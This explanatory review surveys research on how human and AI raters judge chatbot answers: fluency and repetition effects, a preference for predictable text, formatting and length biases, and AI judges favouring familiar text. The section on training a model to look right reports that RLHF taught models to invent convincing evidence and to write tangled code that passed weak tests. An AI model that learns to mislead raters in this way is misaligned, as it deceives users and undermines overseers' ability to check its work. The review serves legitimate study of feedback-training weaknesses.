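| Participants only read or heard the statements at first | 0.47 |
| Participants did an unrelated task with them at first | 0.42 |
| Participants judged their truth at first | 0.10 |
| Participants got a warning at first that some might be false | 0.34 |
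| Participants got a sign that the particular statement was false | −0.18 |

The effect nearly disappears when people judge a statement's truth the first time they see it, though Ye and colleagues note that this protection seems to fade after about two days. Raters who check each answer for truth may not be protected against popular misconceptions, because they met them long before they started rating, usually in settings where nobody asked them to judge. A general warning made no reliable difference. A sign that a particular statement was false reversed the effect on average, so that people believed repeated statements less than new ones. However, simple labels such as "false" had no reliable effect in the few studies that tried them.

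Repetition raised belief in true and false statements by similar amounts. It also raised belief when the second version had the same meaning but different wording. This case is more relevant to language models, whose answers seldom copy a familiar sentence exactly. Individual studies have found the effect even in people who were paid to be accurate or who knew enough to recognise that the statement was false. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements (0.41), perhaps because people read headlines more warily.

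Ease may not fully explain why people believe repeated statements. In a rival theory, repetition strengthens the links between the ideas in a statement, and people believe it because those ideas now fit together in memory. If so, an answer that fits what a rater already associates with the subject would seem true, and clear print or smooth prose would matter less.

### Rhymes and usernames

In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) removed the rhyme from 30 unfamiliar sayings while trying to preserve their meaning. They replaced one of the rhyming words with a synonym, so "Woes unite foes" became "Misfortunes unite foes" or "Woes unite enemies". Sixty students rated how accurately each saying described human behaviour. On a nine-point scale, the rhyming versions averaged 6.38 and the two sets of altered versions averaged 5.15 and 5.33. All 60 students said no when asked whether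 rhyming sayings are more accurate than others.

Some substitutions slightly change a saying's meaning. "Great spenders are bad lenders" is more plausible than "Great buyers are bad lenders", regardless of rhyme, although 20 students in a pilot study saw no difference in meaning between the versions. The students also found the rhyming and altered sayings equally easy to understand, which is a problem for an explanation based on ease. The researchers first suggested that people treat beauty as a sign of truth, as in Keats's line that "beauty is truth". In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), they instead attributed the effect to ease of processing. They also found that rhyme had a smaller advantage when they cautioned people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its content.

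Such cautions do not always help. *Make It Short and Easy* (Silva, Chrobot and colleagues, 2017) reports ten experiments with 608 people on how far they would trust an eBay seller. In the first, 58 people rated 30 invented profiles, each with a star rating and a meaningless username. The names ranged from SIBU to VLEGTIQCLAPL, each followed by three digits. On a ten-point scale of trustworthiness, sellers with easy names averaged 5.18 and those with the hardest names averaged 3.97. Sellers with about five stars averaged 5.44, and those with about three averaged 3.69.

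The hard-to-pronounce names were also longer, so a later experiment varied length and pronunciation separately. An easily pronounced name added 0.41 points on a nine-point scale, a short name 0.33 and a good reputation 1.65. Reputation mattered more, but it did not cancel the name's influence. In another experiment, Silva and colleagues told some participants that pronunciation or length had nothing to do with trustworthiness and asked them to disregard it. These participants' ratings followed the same pattern as everyone else's.

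The researchers tested whether people took the hard names as foreign or as a sign of carelessness or a new account, and rejected all three explanations. They also found that people trusted sellers more when the product description was easier to read, which is closer to what happens when someone rates a chatbot's answer. The size of the username effect may be partly due to the instructions, because the researchers told the first participants to pay attention to the names in case they mattered later. The sellers did not exist, so nobody could be wrong about their honesty. The experiments show only that an uninformative name changed people's trust when better information was on the same screen.

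### Believing without liking

If ease is pleasant, people might believe easy statements simply because they like them. Typical answers would then seem true for the same reason they seem attractive. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011), in *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect*, tested this with 60 invented claims, each in a cheerful and a gloomy version. For example, one cheerful version said that over 100 people a year succeed in climbing a certain mountain, and its gloomy counterpart said that over 100 die trying. The cheerful versions made people feel much better, but their average truth rating was 54 out of 100, compared with 53 for the gloomy ones. Among the cheerful versions, the claims that felt best did seem slightly truer.

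The researchers then repeated half of a larger set of statements. Repetition raised belief about as much for gloomy claims as for cheerful ones, so good feelings did not explain its effect. For neutral trivia, whether a statement was true made little difference to people's judgements when they did not know the subject. Participants who had no information about the earlier statements judged the following shares of the trivia statements true.

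| Neutral statements | Seen before | New |
|---|---|---|
| In fact true | 75% | 38% |
| In fact false | 72% | 39% |

These figures come from only 18 people, who were nearly twice as likely to accept a statement if they had seen it once before. Whether the statement was true made almost no difference. A rater could therefore mark a familiar falsehood as correct even if they disliked its message.

### Why ease is usually a good guide

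Experimenters choose statements so that familiarity and truth are unrelated, but in ordinary life the two are related. Reber and Unkelbach argue that people are justified in using ease of processing as a sign of truth as long as most of the statements they encounter are true. They adopt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that yields enough true beliefs, and they count better than chance as enough.

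Let $p$ be the share of familiar statements that are true, and $j$ the share of familiar statements that a person accepts. If the person cannot otherwise tell true from false, the chance of a correct judgement is

$$P(\text{correct}) = pj + (1-p)(1-j)$$

The first term covers truths that the person accepts, and the second covers falsehoods that the person rejects. In an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, students accepted about 60% of the statements they had seen half an hour earlier. If 90% of familiar statements are true, someone who accepts 60% of them is right with probability $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4$, or 58%. That is better than chance, as is the result for any value of $p$ above one half. Someone who accepted every familiar statement would be right 90% of the time.

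Nobody has measured $p$ directly, but there are reasons to think it is high. People mostly say what they believe, and a comparison of cancer information on Wikipedia and in a professional database found errors in fewer than 2% of cases on both. Wrong answers also vary more than right ones, so a truth is usually more familiar than any single error. Reber and Unkelbach give the example of the Great Pyramid's height, which has one correct figure and many plausible wrong ones.

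This second reason matters more for pairwise comparisons. The formula treats all familiar statements as equally easy, whether they are true or false. If so, ease indicates that people have met a statement before, but it cannot help them choose between a familiar truth and a familiar falsehood. It can help with that choice only if the truth is more familiar than the particular error it is compared with. The pyramid argument gives a reason to expect this, except, as Reber and Unkelbach note, where "a specific falsehood is established".

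Advertisers and political campaigners repeat claims because repetition persuades people, and this can establish falsehoods. News coverage can do the same without anyone meaning to deceive. In the 1970s, when Lichtenstein and colleagues studied how people judge causes of death, stomach cancer killed about five times as many people as homicide, but people heard about homicide far more often.

The defence also covers only statements that a person has met before. A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's paper did the calculation for all possible statements instead. Suppose one statement in 1,000 is true, and a third of the true ones feel easy but only one in 1,000 of the false ones does. An easy statement is then 250 times as likely to be true as a statement picked at random, but still false three times out of four. A language model can write an easy sentence that nobody has met before, so the ease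 of reading it is not evidence that other people have been repeating it.

### Right overall, wrong on common errors

A rater who picks whichever answer is easier to process can do well overall and still fail on the questions where help is most needed. Suppose a rater sees 100 pairs of answers, one true and one false, on subjects they know nothing about. In 90 pairs, the true answer is more familiar. In the other 10, the false answer is a common error and more familiar, such as that Sydney, rather than Canberra, is the capital of Australia.

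| How the choice is made | Correct where the truth is more familiar (of 90) | Correct where the error is more familiar (of 10) | Correct overall (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| One rater who picks the easier answer 60% of the time | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| One rater who always picks the easier answer | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Majority of 101 raters who each pick it 60% of the time | about 88 | about 0 | about 88 |

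The rater with a slight leaning towards ease does better than the coin overall but worse on common errors. Adding raters makes the results on common errors even worse. If they choose independently, a majority of 101 picks the easier answer about 98 times in 100, because their random mistakes cancel out and their shared leaning remains. A developer who looked only at the overall score would see it rise from 58% to 88% and might conclude that the raters had become reliable.

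The example assumes that the rater knows nothing about the answer, but a rater who knows that the capital is Canberra will choose it. The example also fixes the share of common errors at 10%, but that share could change. If a model improves until it rarely makes obvious mistakes, its remaining false answers may be mostly ones that many people believe. Once the error is the more familiar answer in over half of the pairs, a rater who picks the answer that is easier to process does worse than chance overall.

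### Learning to distrust ease

People can learn to treat ease of processing as a sign that a claim is false. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) proposed that people trust ease only because experience has taught them that easily processed claims are usually true. To test this, he first showed participants statements they knew to be true or false, such as that a day has 24 hours or that aluminium is heavier than gold. One group saw the true statements in easily read colours and the false ones in faint colours; for another group, the colours were reversed. Everyone then judged obscure claims, such as one about how cactuses reproduce. The first group believed the easily read claims more, as usual, while the second group believed the faint ones more.

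In a further experiment, people who had been trained using colour to distrust ease of processing also became less inclined to believe repeated statements. In later experiments, the colour training did not carry over to repetition, and the usual trust in ease was harder to reverse when the training itself used repetition. Raters who learn to distrust one kind of ease may therefore still trust another.

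*Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* further supports the idea that people learn what ease of processing means. Repetition can make information seem more fake, which should not happen if ease worked only by making things pleasant. The results also count against the view, which some researchers favour for faces, that ease merely amplifies an existing reaction.

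Both Unkelbach's training and the signs of falsehood in the table above gave people information about which statements were false. Without that information, seeing many false statements does not seem to change the effect of repetition. Ye and colleagues found that the effect was about the same size regardless of the share of true statements in an experiment. Raters could learn from feedback on their own mistakes, especially where a common error had seemed right. But someone would first have to establish the correct answers, and developers rely on approval most heavily where they cannot reliably check answers.

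## Whether raters prefer the more predictable text

Hardly anyone in the experiments described so far was judging a chatbot's answer. Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public collection of ratings from the chipmaker Nvidia, to find out whether people who do that job also lean towards the typical. According to *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), one of Nvidia's own models wrote four answers to each of about 10,000 prompts. Some 200 contractors in the United States then scored the answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They scored each answer separately, so any pairs come from comparing the scores afterwards.

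Zhang and colleagues found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They calculated each answer's log-probability per token under a base model. They fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to the helpfulness scores, replacing the difference in hidden scores with the difference in log-probability times a weight. If predictability were unrelated to helpfulness, the weight would be about zero. It was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5. The standard error was 0.07 in both cases, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

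When one answer was more predictable than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of having the higher helpfulness score rose by a factor of 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the base model. That would raise an even chance of scoring higher to about 59%. The reported figures imply that one standard deviation is about 0.6, so each token is on average nearly twice as probable in the more predictable answer. A fairly large difference in wording therefore produces a modest advantage.

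The researchers also fitted the formula to all 28,283 pairs, adding the difference in correctness. The weights fell to 0.46 and 0.49. A difference of one standard deviation in predictability now multiplied the odds of being preferred by about 1.8, because these pairs differed more in predictability.

### Four more datasets

Most preference datasets have no separate scores for correctness, so Zhang and colleagues applied a simpler test to four of them. They drew 2,500 pairs from each and counted how often a base model assigned the preferred text the higher probability. They repeated the count with five base models of different sizes.

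| Dataset | Who judged | Pairs in which the preferred text was more predictable |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 (Nvidia's successor to HelpSteer) | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | A mixture | 58.8–61.7% |

Chance would give 50%, and the margin of error with 2,500 pairs is about two points either way, so every figure but the lowest is clearly above chance. But only two of the datasets consist entirely of human judgements. GPT-4 made the choices in UltraFeedback, and Skywork combines several sources, including HelpSteer2, so the Skywork result partly repeats another row of the table.

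Of the four, the summaries are the closest to the textbook form of preference training, because people compared two texts directly, but their result is also the closest to chance. This does not fit the fluency account well. If contrast makes ease more appealing, as it did with clear and noisy drawings, direct comparison should produce the largest effect. One possible reason for the small effect is that two short summaries of the same post are unlikely to differ much in predictability, and the test gives small differences in probability the same weight as large ones.

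Within each family of base models, the larger model gave rates at least as high as the smaller model's. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a stronger bias. But a larger model also encodes more facts and handles arguments better, so the text to which it assigns higher probability may be better, and this test does not control for quality.

### What else makes an answer predictable

Even in the HelpSteer test, two equally correct answers can differ in ways that matter to a reader, since one may ramble or contradict itself. The contractors' coherence scores have a correlation of 0.63 with their helpfulness scores. Wang and colleagues, who made the data, use the probability that a base model gives to a text as an automatic measure of coherence, because a good base model can nearly always distinguish a text from a shuffled copy of it. Zhang and colleagues treat much the same quantity as typicality.

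Coherence may still not explain the whole effect. Correctness has a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness and alone accounts for about 72.7% of its variation. Adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises that to 73.0%, so the coherence scores add almost nothing to the prediction. The rest of the effect could be a real typicality bias, but it could also come from flaws too small to change a score on a five-step scale. The average answer already scored 3.3 out of 4 for coherence. All the scores are public, so anyone could repeat the regression with coherence and verbosity included.

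Completeness is a smaller worry, because Wang and colleagues told the contractors that a correct answer includes all the relevant facts and avoids errors. Two answers with the same score may still differ somewhat in how much they cover.

A more serious problem is that a single model wrote all the answers, choosing its words partly at random. A less predictable answer may contain a fresh idea, or the model may have happened to pick an unlikely word and then had to continue from there. Many of the prompts also asked the model to summarise, rewrite or extract information from a supplied text, and an unusual answer to such a request is often wrong. The result therefore provides little evidence about jokes and stories, where a preference for the typical would reduce variety most.

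Length also complicates the measurement. A base model has more context to predict from as a text goes on, so a longer answer tends to have a higher average log-probability. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) reports an extreme case in which a model answered a request for a story with the single word "Silence". Its surprise score (the negative log-probability per token) was 6.2. The researchers then added the prompt to the scoring model's input, and ordinary stories scored about 2 or less.

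Zhang and colleagues also define their measure given the prompt, which removes the worst of this distortion. But if raters prefer long answers, that could explain part of their apparent preference for predictable text. In HelpSteer, verbosity has a correlation of 0.26 with helpfulness. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes the successor dataset, reports correlations of only 0.06 for verbosity and 0.08 for length itself. The more predictable answer still won more often than chance in that dataset, so length is unlikely to be the main cause of the preference.

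### An attempt to separate predictability from quality

A clean experiment would use pairs of coherent texts with the same facts, length, layout and tone, differing only in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make such pairs of very short stories with Zephyr, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters. They planned to show the pairs to AI judges, but first they scored a sample themselves, from 1 to 5, without knowing which story was meant to be the unusual one.

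The researchers first told Zephyr to write a story that it would give a probability of less than 10%. This didn't make the stories less predictable. They suspect that the model wrote melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, which may be what a base model would predict.

Next the researchers raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often. Predictability fell sharply, but so did quality. The four stories sampled this way scored 2, 3, 4 and 4, while the ordinary stories paired with them all scored 5. In the worst, a river appears on a map, then turns out not to have existed for centuries, and then is missing from the same map. The researchers also tried pairing ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. The gap in predictability was smaller, and two of the four less predictable stories were still incoherent.

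The two researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs. Eight pairs from one small model are weak evidence about raters in general, and half were deliberately extreme cases. But a regression like the one on HelpSteer would have counted these six choices as typicality bias, even though the raters had good reason for at least some of them. Nik Khah and Bahreini dropped the plan to use AI judges because a judge that preferred the predictable stories might have been right.

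A fair test needs unusual stories that are coherent, whether a person or a model writes them. It should also check that readers agree with the base model about which text is more typical, because the model is trained on far more text than any rater has read and may assign high probability to text that a rater finds unusual.

### Length, layout and jargon

Raters also reward features that have no obvious connection to typicality. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) analysed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. People also tended to choose answers with bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. In a separate set of comparisons judged by GPT-4, the preferred answers averaged 325 words and the rejected ones 239.

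A longer answer may contain more of what the user wanted, and a list may suit the question. To isolate the effect of layout, the same team took answers with a given feature and removed only that feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with human judges as well as models. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add a feature, then rewrite the result to remove the feature. Both versions had therefore been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature, which is close to what a test of typicality would need. They tested length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each and three human judgements per pair.

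Reward models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people's choices were similar. But for both jargon and vagueness, the reward models' scores went against the choice of most human judges in more than half of the pairs, usually because the jargon or the vague answer scored higher. Across all five features, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of a feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while reward models were more likely to score it higher (+0.36).

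These reward models were all trained on the Skywork data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time, and when only one contained a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. A slight bias in the data can evidently become much stronger in the reward model, and *From Lists to Emojis* confirms this by experiment. Adding pairs that favoured lists, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised the rate at which a reward model preferred lists from 51% to 77.5%. Training without a reward model doesn't avoid the problem. In *BA-DPO* (2026), DPO learned annotators' shared biases in every setting and model tested, including real annotators' biases about length and formatting.

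The fluency account fits lists and bold type well, because they make a page easier to take in, but it doesn't fit jargon. One of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples replaces a plain remark about exercise and body weight with a phrase about "adipocyte lipolysis", which few readers would find easier. If people prefer text that is easier to read, they should dislike jargon, and in the controlled pairs they chose it much less often than the reward models did. Jargon's slight advantage in the Skywork data probably has another source. Technical terms often come with real knowledge, and Wang and colleagues included complexity among their scores because people tend to trust experts.

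Log-probability is also a weaker proxy for reading ease when a text contains jargon. A base model trained on thousands of medical papers may assign "lipolysis" a high probability after "adipocyte", while a rater has to look up both words. Log-probability predicts how easily a person will read something only if that person has read the same kinds of text the model was trained on.

The fluency account predicts that people will like vague statements, such as that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", because they are familiar and easy to read. The reward models scored such answers highly, but Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people liked them much less. The questions in this part of the test were mostly about research on language technology, where readers want specifics. People may be more tolerant of vague answers to casual questions.

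The preference for length is also hard to explain by ease of reading, since longer answers take more effort to read. But raters may not always make that effort. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers and had 300 people uncover it with the mouse as they read. Participants were especially likely to skip the later parts of an answer. A long answer can seem thorough without being tiring if the rater reads only the first half.

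The same participants read carefully. In 54% of trials they went back to something they had already read, most often the answer they eventually chose. A quick, pleasant reaction to easy text would not require this much checking, although having to uncover words with a mouse may make people more deliberate than usual. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a large public collection of human choices from Anthropic. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) analysed the same collection and found that features such as length had only weak effects on their own. Raters' choices there evidently depend on a good deal besides surface features.

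### Expert and ordinary readers

Fiction is a better place than summaries or extraction tasks to look for a preference that would reduce variety. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, had people rate 200 short stories on eleven qualities, including originality and surprise. Humans wrote half of the stories and five AI models wrote the other half, and the raters did not know which were which. The researchers measured predictability by perplexity, which rises as log-probability per token falls.

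Readers gave slightly higher ratings to the more predictable stories. The correlation with perplexity was strongest for effectiveness (−0.23) and elaboration (−0.21). Predictability therefore accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in ratings, and some of that may reflect coherence. Readers rated the AI stories higher for authenticity and elaboration but showed no reliable preference on the other nine qualities.

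Who the raters are can matter more than this. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from creative writing programmes, and three AI models imitate passages by 50 acclaimed authors. The writers and 131 people with no such training then compared human and AI passages without knowing who had written them.

When the models worked only from a prompt, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. The untrained readers preferred the AI passage, often calling it "easier to follow" or praising its flow and clarity. Experts wrote more about narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. These explanations fit the fluency account, though people do not always know why they like something.

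The researchers also trained the models further on each author's complete works. The experts then preferred the AI passage 62% of the time, and the untrained readers still preferred it. The change suggests that the experts had objected to the models' usual style rather than to machine writing itself. Nobody measured how predictable the passages were, so the experiment does not show that untrained readers chose the AI because its prose was typical. It does suggest that hiring untrained readers to compare stories will produce a different model from hiring experts.

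### When a model is the judge

Language models now make many of the comparisons that developers use for training, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. Although the psychology of ease was developed to describe people, a language model has a direct measure of familiarity, the probability it assigns to a text, and this may affect which text it prefers.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) investigated why models favour their own answers. They had eight models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and compared the models' choices with people's votes. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other model's answer.

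The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they looked for the cause in six open models. They sorted the pairs by how much the two answers differed in perplexity. Four of the six models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than human voters did. For most of the models, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that models favour their own answers because the text is familiar to them. The comparison with human voters is useful because it accounts for people's own preference for predictable text, whether or not quality explains that preference. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models gave similar results, but all the models in this part of the study are now old.

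Familiarity does not seem to be the whole explanation. Pombal, Rei and Martins, in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), looked only at the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to each judge. If familiarity were the only cause, judges should have treated their own outputs and other models' alike within this group. They still favoured their own on programming tasks (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no favouritism), but hardly did on health questions (1.03).

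Other evidence suggests that models share a preference for AI-written text. In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between a human description and an AI description of the same product, research paper or film. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. If the AI descriptions were more predictable, which neither study measured, people tended to prefer the less predictable text.

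This shared preference may extend beyond predictability. According to *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), the known biases of AI judges include favouring confident answers and favouring specific details and complex terminology. Training a model on preferences also does not necessarily make it favour predictable text more strongly, since Nik Khah and Bahreini found that such training barely changed how two small models judged stories.

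In Tutone and colleagues' experiment, an AI judge rated the same 200 stories as the human readers. It gave every AI story the maximum score of 5 for originality, while the human stories averaged 4.68. Its scores on all eleven qualities fell as perplexity rose, and the link was among the strongest for originality and novelty. Some of this link may come from a general preference for AI stories rather than from predictability. Either way, a developer who used such a judge to make a model more original would reward the more predictable stories.

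## Whether raters prefer a fluent answer to a correct one

A preference for predictable prose makes stories more alike. In factual answers, it could also lead to errors if raters choose a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy correct one. In laboratory experiments, people tend to believe statements that are easy to process, but this may not apply to raters, who compare whole answers and may be looking for mistakes.

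### Planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write six kinds of answer to each of 40 everyday questions. Some were correct, some contained factual errors, and some were correct but had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in a long and a short version. One wrong answer, about dealing with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

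The answers were compared in pairs by 377 crowd workers. Twenty people with master's degrees, whom the researchers call experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which work much like Bradley-Terry scores. An answer with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
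| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| About three major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

The crowd workers rated answers with major errors above short correct ones, and about level with ungrammatical correct ones. Much of the first result is due to length, since a 50-word answer may leave out things the reader wanted. When both answers were long and well written, the crowd did prefer the correct one, but its lead of 66 rating points means it would win only about 59 comparisons in 100, counting a tie as half a win. With the experts' ratings, it would win about 83. The experts also preferred clumsily written correct answers to well-written ones with errors, although their ratings are rough, because some of the twelve versions appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

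Wu and Aji then asked GPT-4 and the crowd workers to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This made GPT-4 better at judging accuracy but did not reliably help the crowd workers. They may not have known which claims were false, or may not have taken the time to find out.

Today's models make fewer blunders of this kind, but readers still struggle to notice them. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2025 experiment in which 5,151 American users of generative AI each studied a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong versions told people to water the plant every day, or multiplied force by mass to get acceleration.

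On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, correct answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. Some screenshots also showed how confident the chatbot was, and high rather than low confidence raised ratings by about 0.15 points, as much as being correct did. When the researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct, this affected participants' trust in the chatbot far more than anything else did, so they cared about accuracy even though they could hardly detect it. Raters who see two conflicting answers have a little more information, because they know that at least one is wrong.

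### Confident tone and irrelevant citations

People who can't check a claim may judge it by how it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd workers to score answers for overall quality and another to mark specific errors. Refusals to answer lowered the quality score the most, much more than factual errors did.

The researchers then told models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and in either simple words or technical language. They checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. The workers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the cautious answers had fewer, perhaps because they were shorter and claimed less.

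This result is about tone, since a confident sentence is not necessarily easier to read than a tentative one. The instruction to use simple words is closer to a test of fluency, and the results contradict the idea that raters prefer fluent answers. Simpler language made no reliable difference to how many factual errors the crowd workers reported, and answers that seemed more complex tended to get higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.53, against 0.68 for assertiveness).

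*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an experiment with 210 people, suggests that caution still lowers approval. Participants read messages from a partner who was following instructions to place puzzle pieces, and rated how likely each move was to be correct. Generic messages scored 78 out of 100 and hedged ones 56. Part of that drop came from added detail, since detailed messages without hedging scored 67. But people who read the hedged messages were better at telling right moves from wrong ones, so training on such ratings would discourage hedging even though it helps people judge.

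Citations can also make an answer seem reliable. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked their own questions and compared answers from two chatbots with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported its claim. Users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 in a model of the votes).

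A claim with an irrelevant citation may still be true, and an answer with many citations may be better in other ways. Users' preference for longer answers was also weaker when they wanted a plain fact. The coefficient for length was 0.334 across all questions but 0.156 for factual look-ups, which made up only a fifth of questions.

### Training a model to look right

These weaknesses matter more if training teaches a model to exploit them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with a reward model based on either judgements of such arguments or votes from Chatbot Arena. The other model wrote programs, and they rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests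 of each program, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

Thirty-five experienced readers and ten programming students judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which, and were paid more for correct judgments. Training raised the share of answers they accepted by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
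|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges had only three minutes for a passage that takes about 15 minutes to read, and only ten minutes for a program. They put in no less effort after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the programs.

Only half of this result fits the idea that raters prefer fluent answers. On the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, whereas the untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. On the programming task, however, approval rewarded code that was harder to read. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students gave up following them and relied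 on a few tests of their own, which the programs passed.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less. That remedy is harder to apply to long free-form answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that some automatic rewards meant to improve factual accuracy credit length, format or brevity. One such reward counts the claims that the evidence supports, so a model can raise its score by adding true but irrelevant statements.

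Nobody seems to have repeated the Wen team's experiment on a 2026 model, but people are still easy to persuade. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants first got about half of a set of questions right, then discussed some of them with an AI assistant for 1.2 minutes on average. When the assistant argued for a false answer, they adopted it in 96% of trials in one condition and 71% in another. The researchers had assigned the assistant these false answers, so the study tested what people will accept, not whether training on approval would lead a model to argue for false answers.

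### What people say they want and what they reward

People say they value factuality slightly more than fluency. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. On average, they gave factuality 88.7 out of 100 for importance, helpfulness 89.6 and fluency 86.8. Reflecting the user's own values came last, at 54.2.

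The ratings also varied with features the survey had not asked about. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. The same increase in lists and headings was associated with a rating 1.9 points higher, and the same increase in refusal language with a rating 2.1 points lower.

Chen and colleagues also devised a simple text measure for each of the seven qualities. The model that wrote an answer and the answer's position on the screen together accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding the seven measures raised this to 22.6%. Adding instead five features that the survey had left out, including length, formatting and refusals, raised it to 23.1%, and adding both sets raised it to 25.6%.

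Nobody checked whether the answers were true, so the results don't show that people ignored the truth. The text measure of factuality counts numbers and capitalised words, so a wrong date scores as well as a right one. The median answer was also only 57 words long, so a longer one may simply have told the user more.

Participants perceived longer answers as more factual. Those who prioritised a particular quality also favoured models that other participants considered strong in it. People seem to reward answers they perceive as factual, and length contributes to that perception.

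### When approval favours the truth

Preference training can also make a model more truthful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT was more truthful than its predecessor, GPT-3, on some tests. InstructGPT was trained on example answers too, so raters' preferences may not explain all of the improvement, but they did not prevent it.

Votes also rank models in roughly the same order as tests of correctness do. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website that works like Chatbot Arena and includes models from 2026. For the 32 ranked models that had scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking by votes had a correlation of 0.75 with those scores.

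Style mattered on Compar:IA too. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in vocabulary variety with 17% higher odds. Standard measures of readability made little difference. These results don't look much like a preference for typical text, since varied vocabulary should, if anything, make a text harder to predict.

Adjusting the ranking for style did not bring it closer to the science scores. The correlation stayed at 0.74 after adjusting for formatting, and fell to 0.66 after adjusting for length and language as well. If the taste for style were pure bias, the correlation should have risen. These differences are uncertain, but they suggest that good presentation is partly a sign of a capable model. Still, a correlation across models is weak evidence of how raters judge a single pair in which the more fluent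 answer is wrong.

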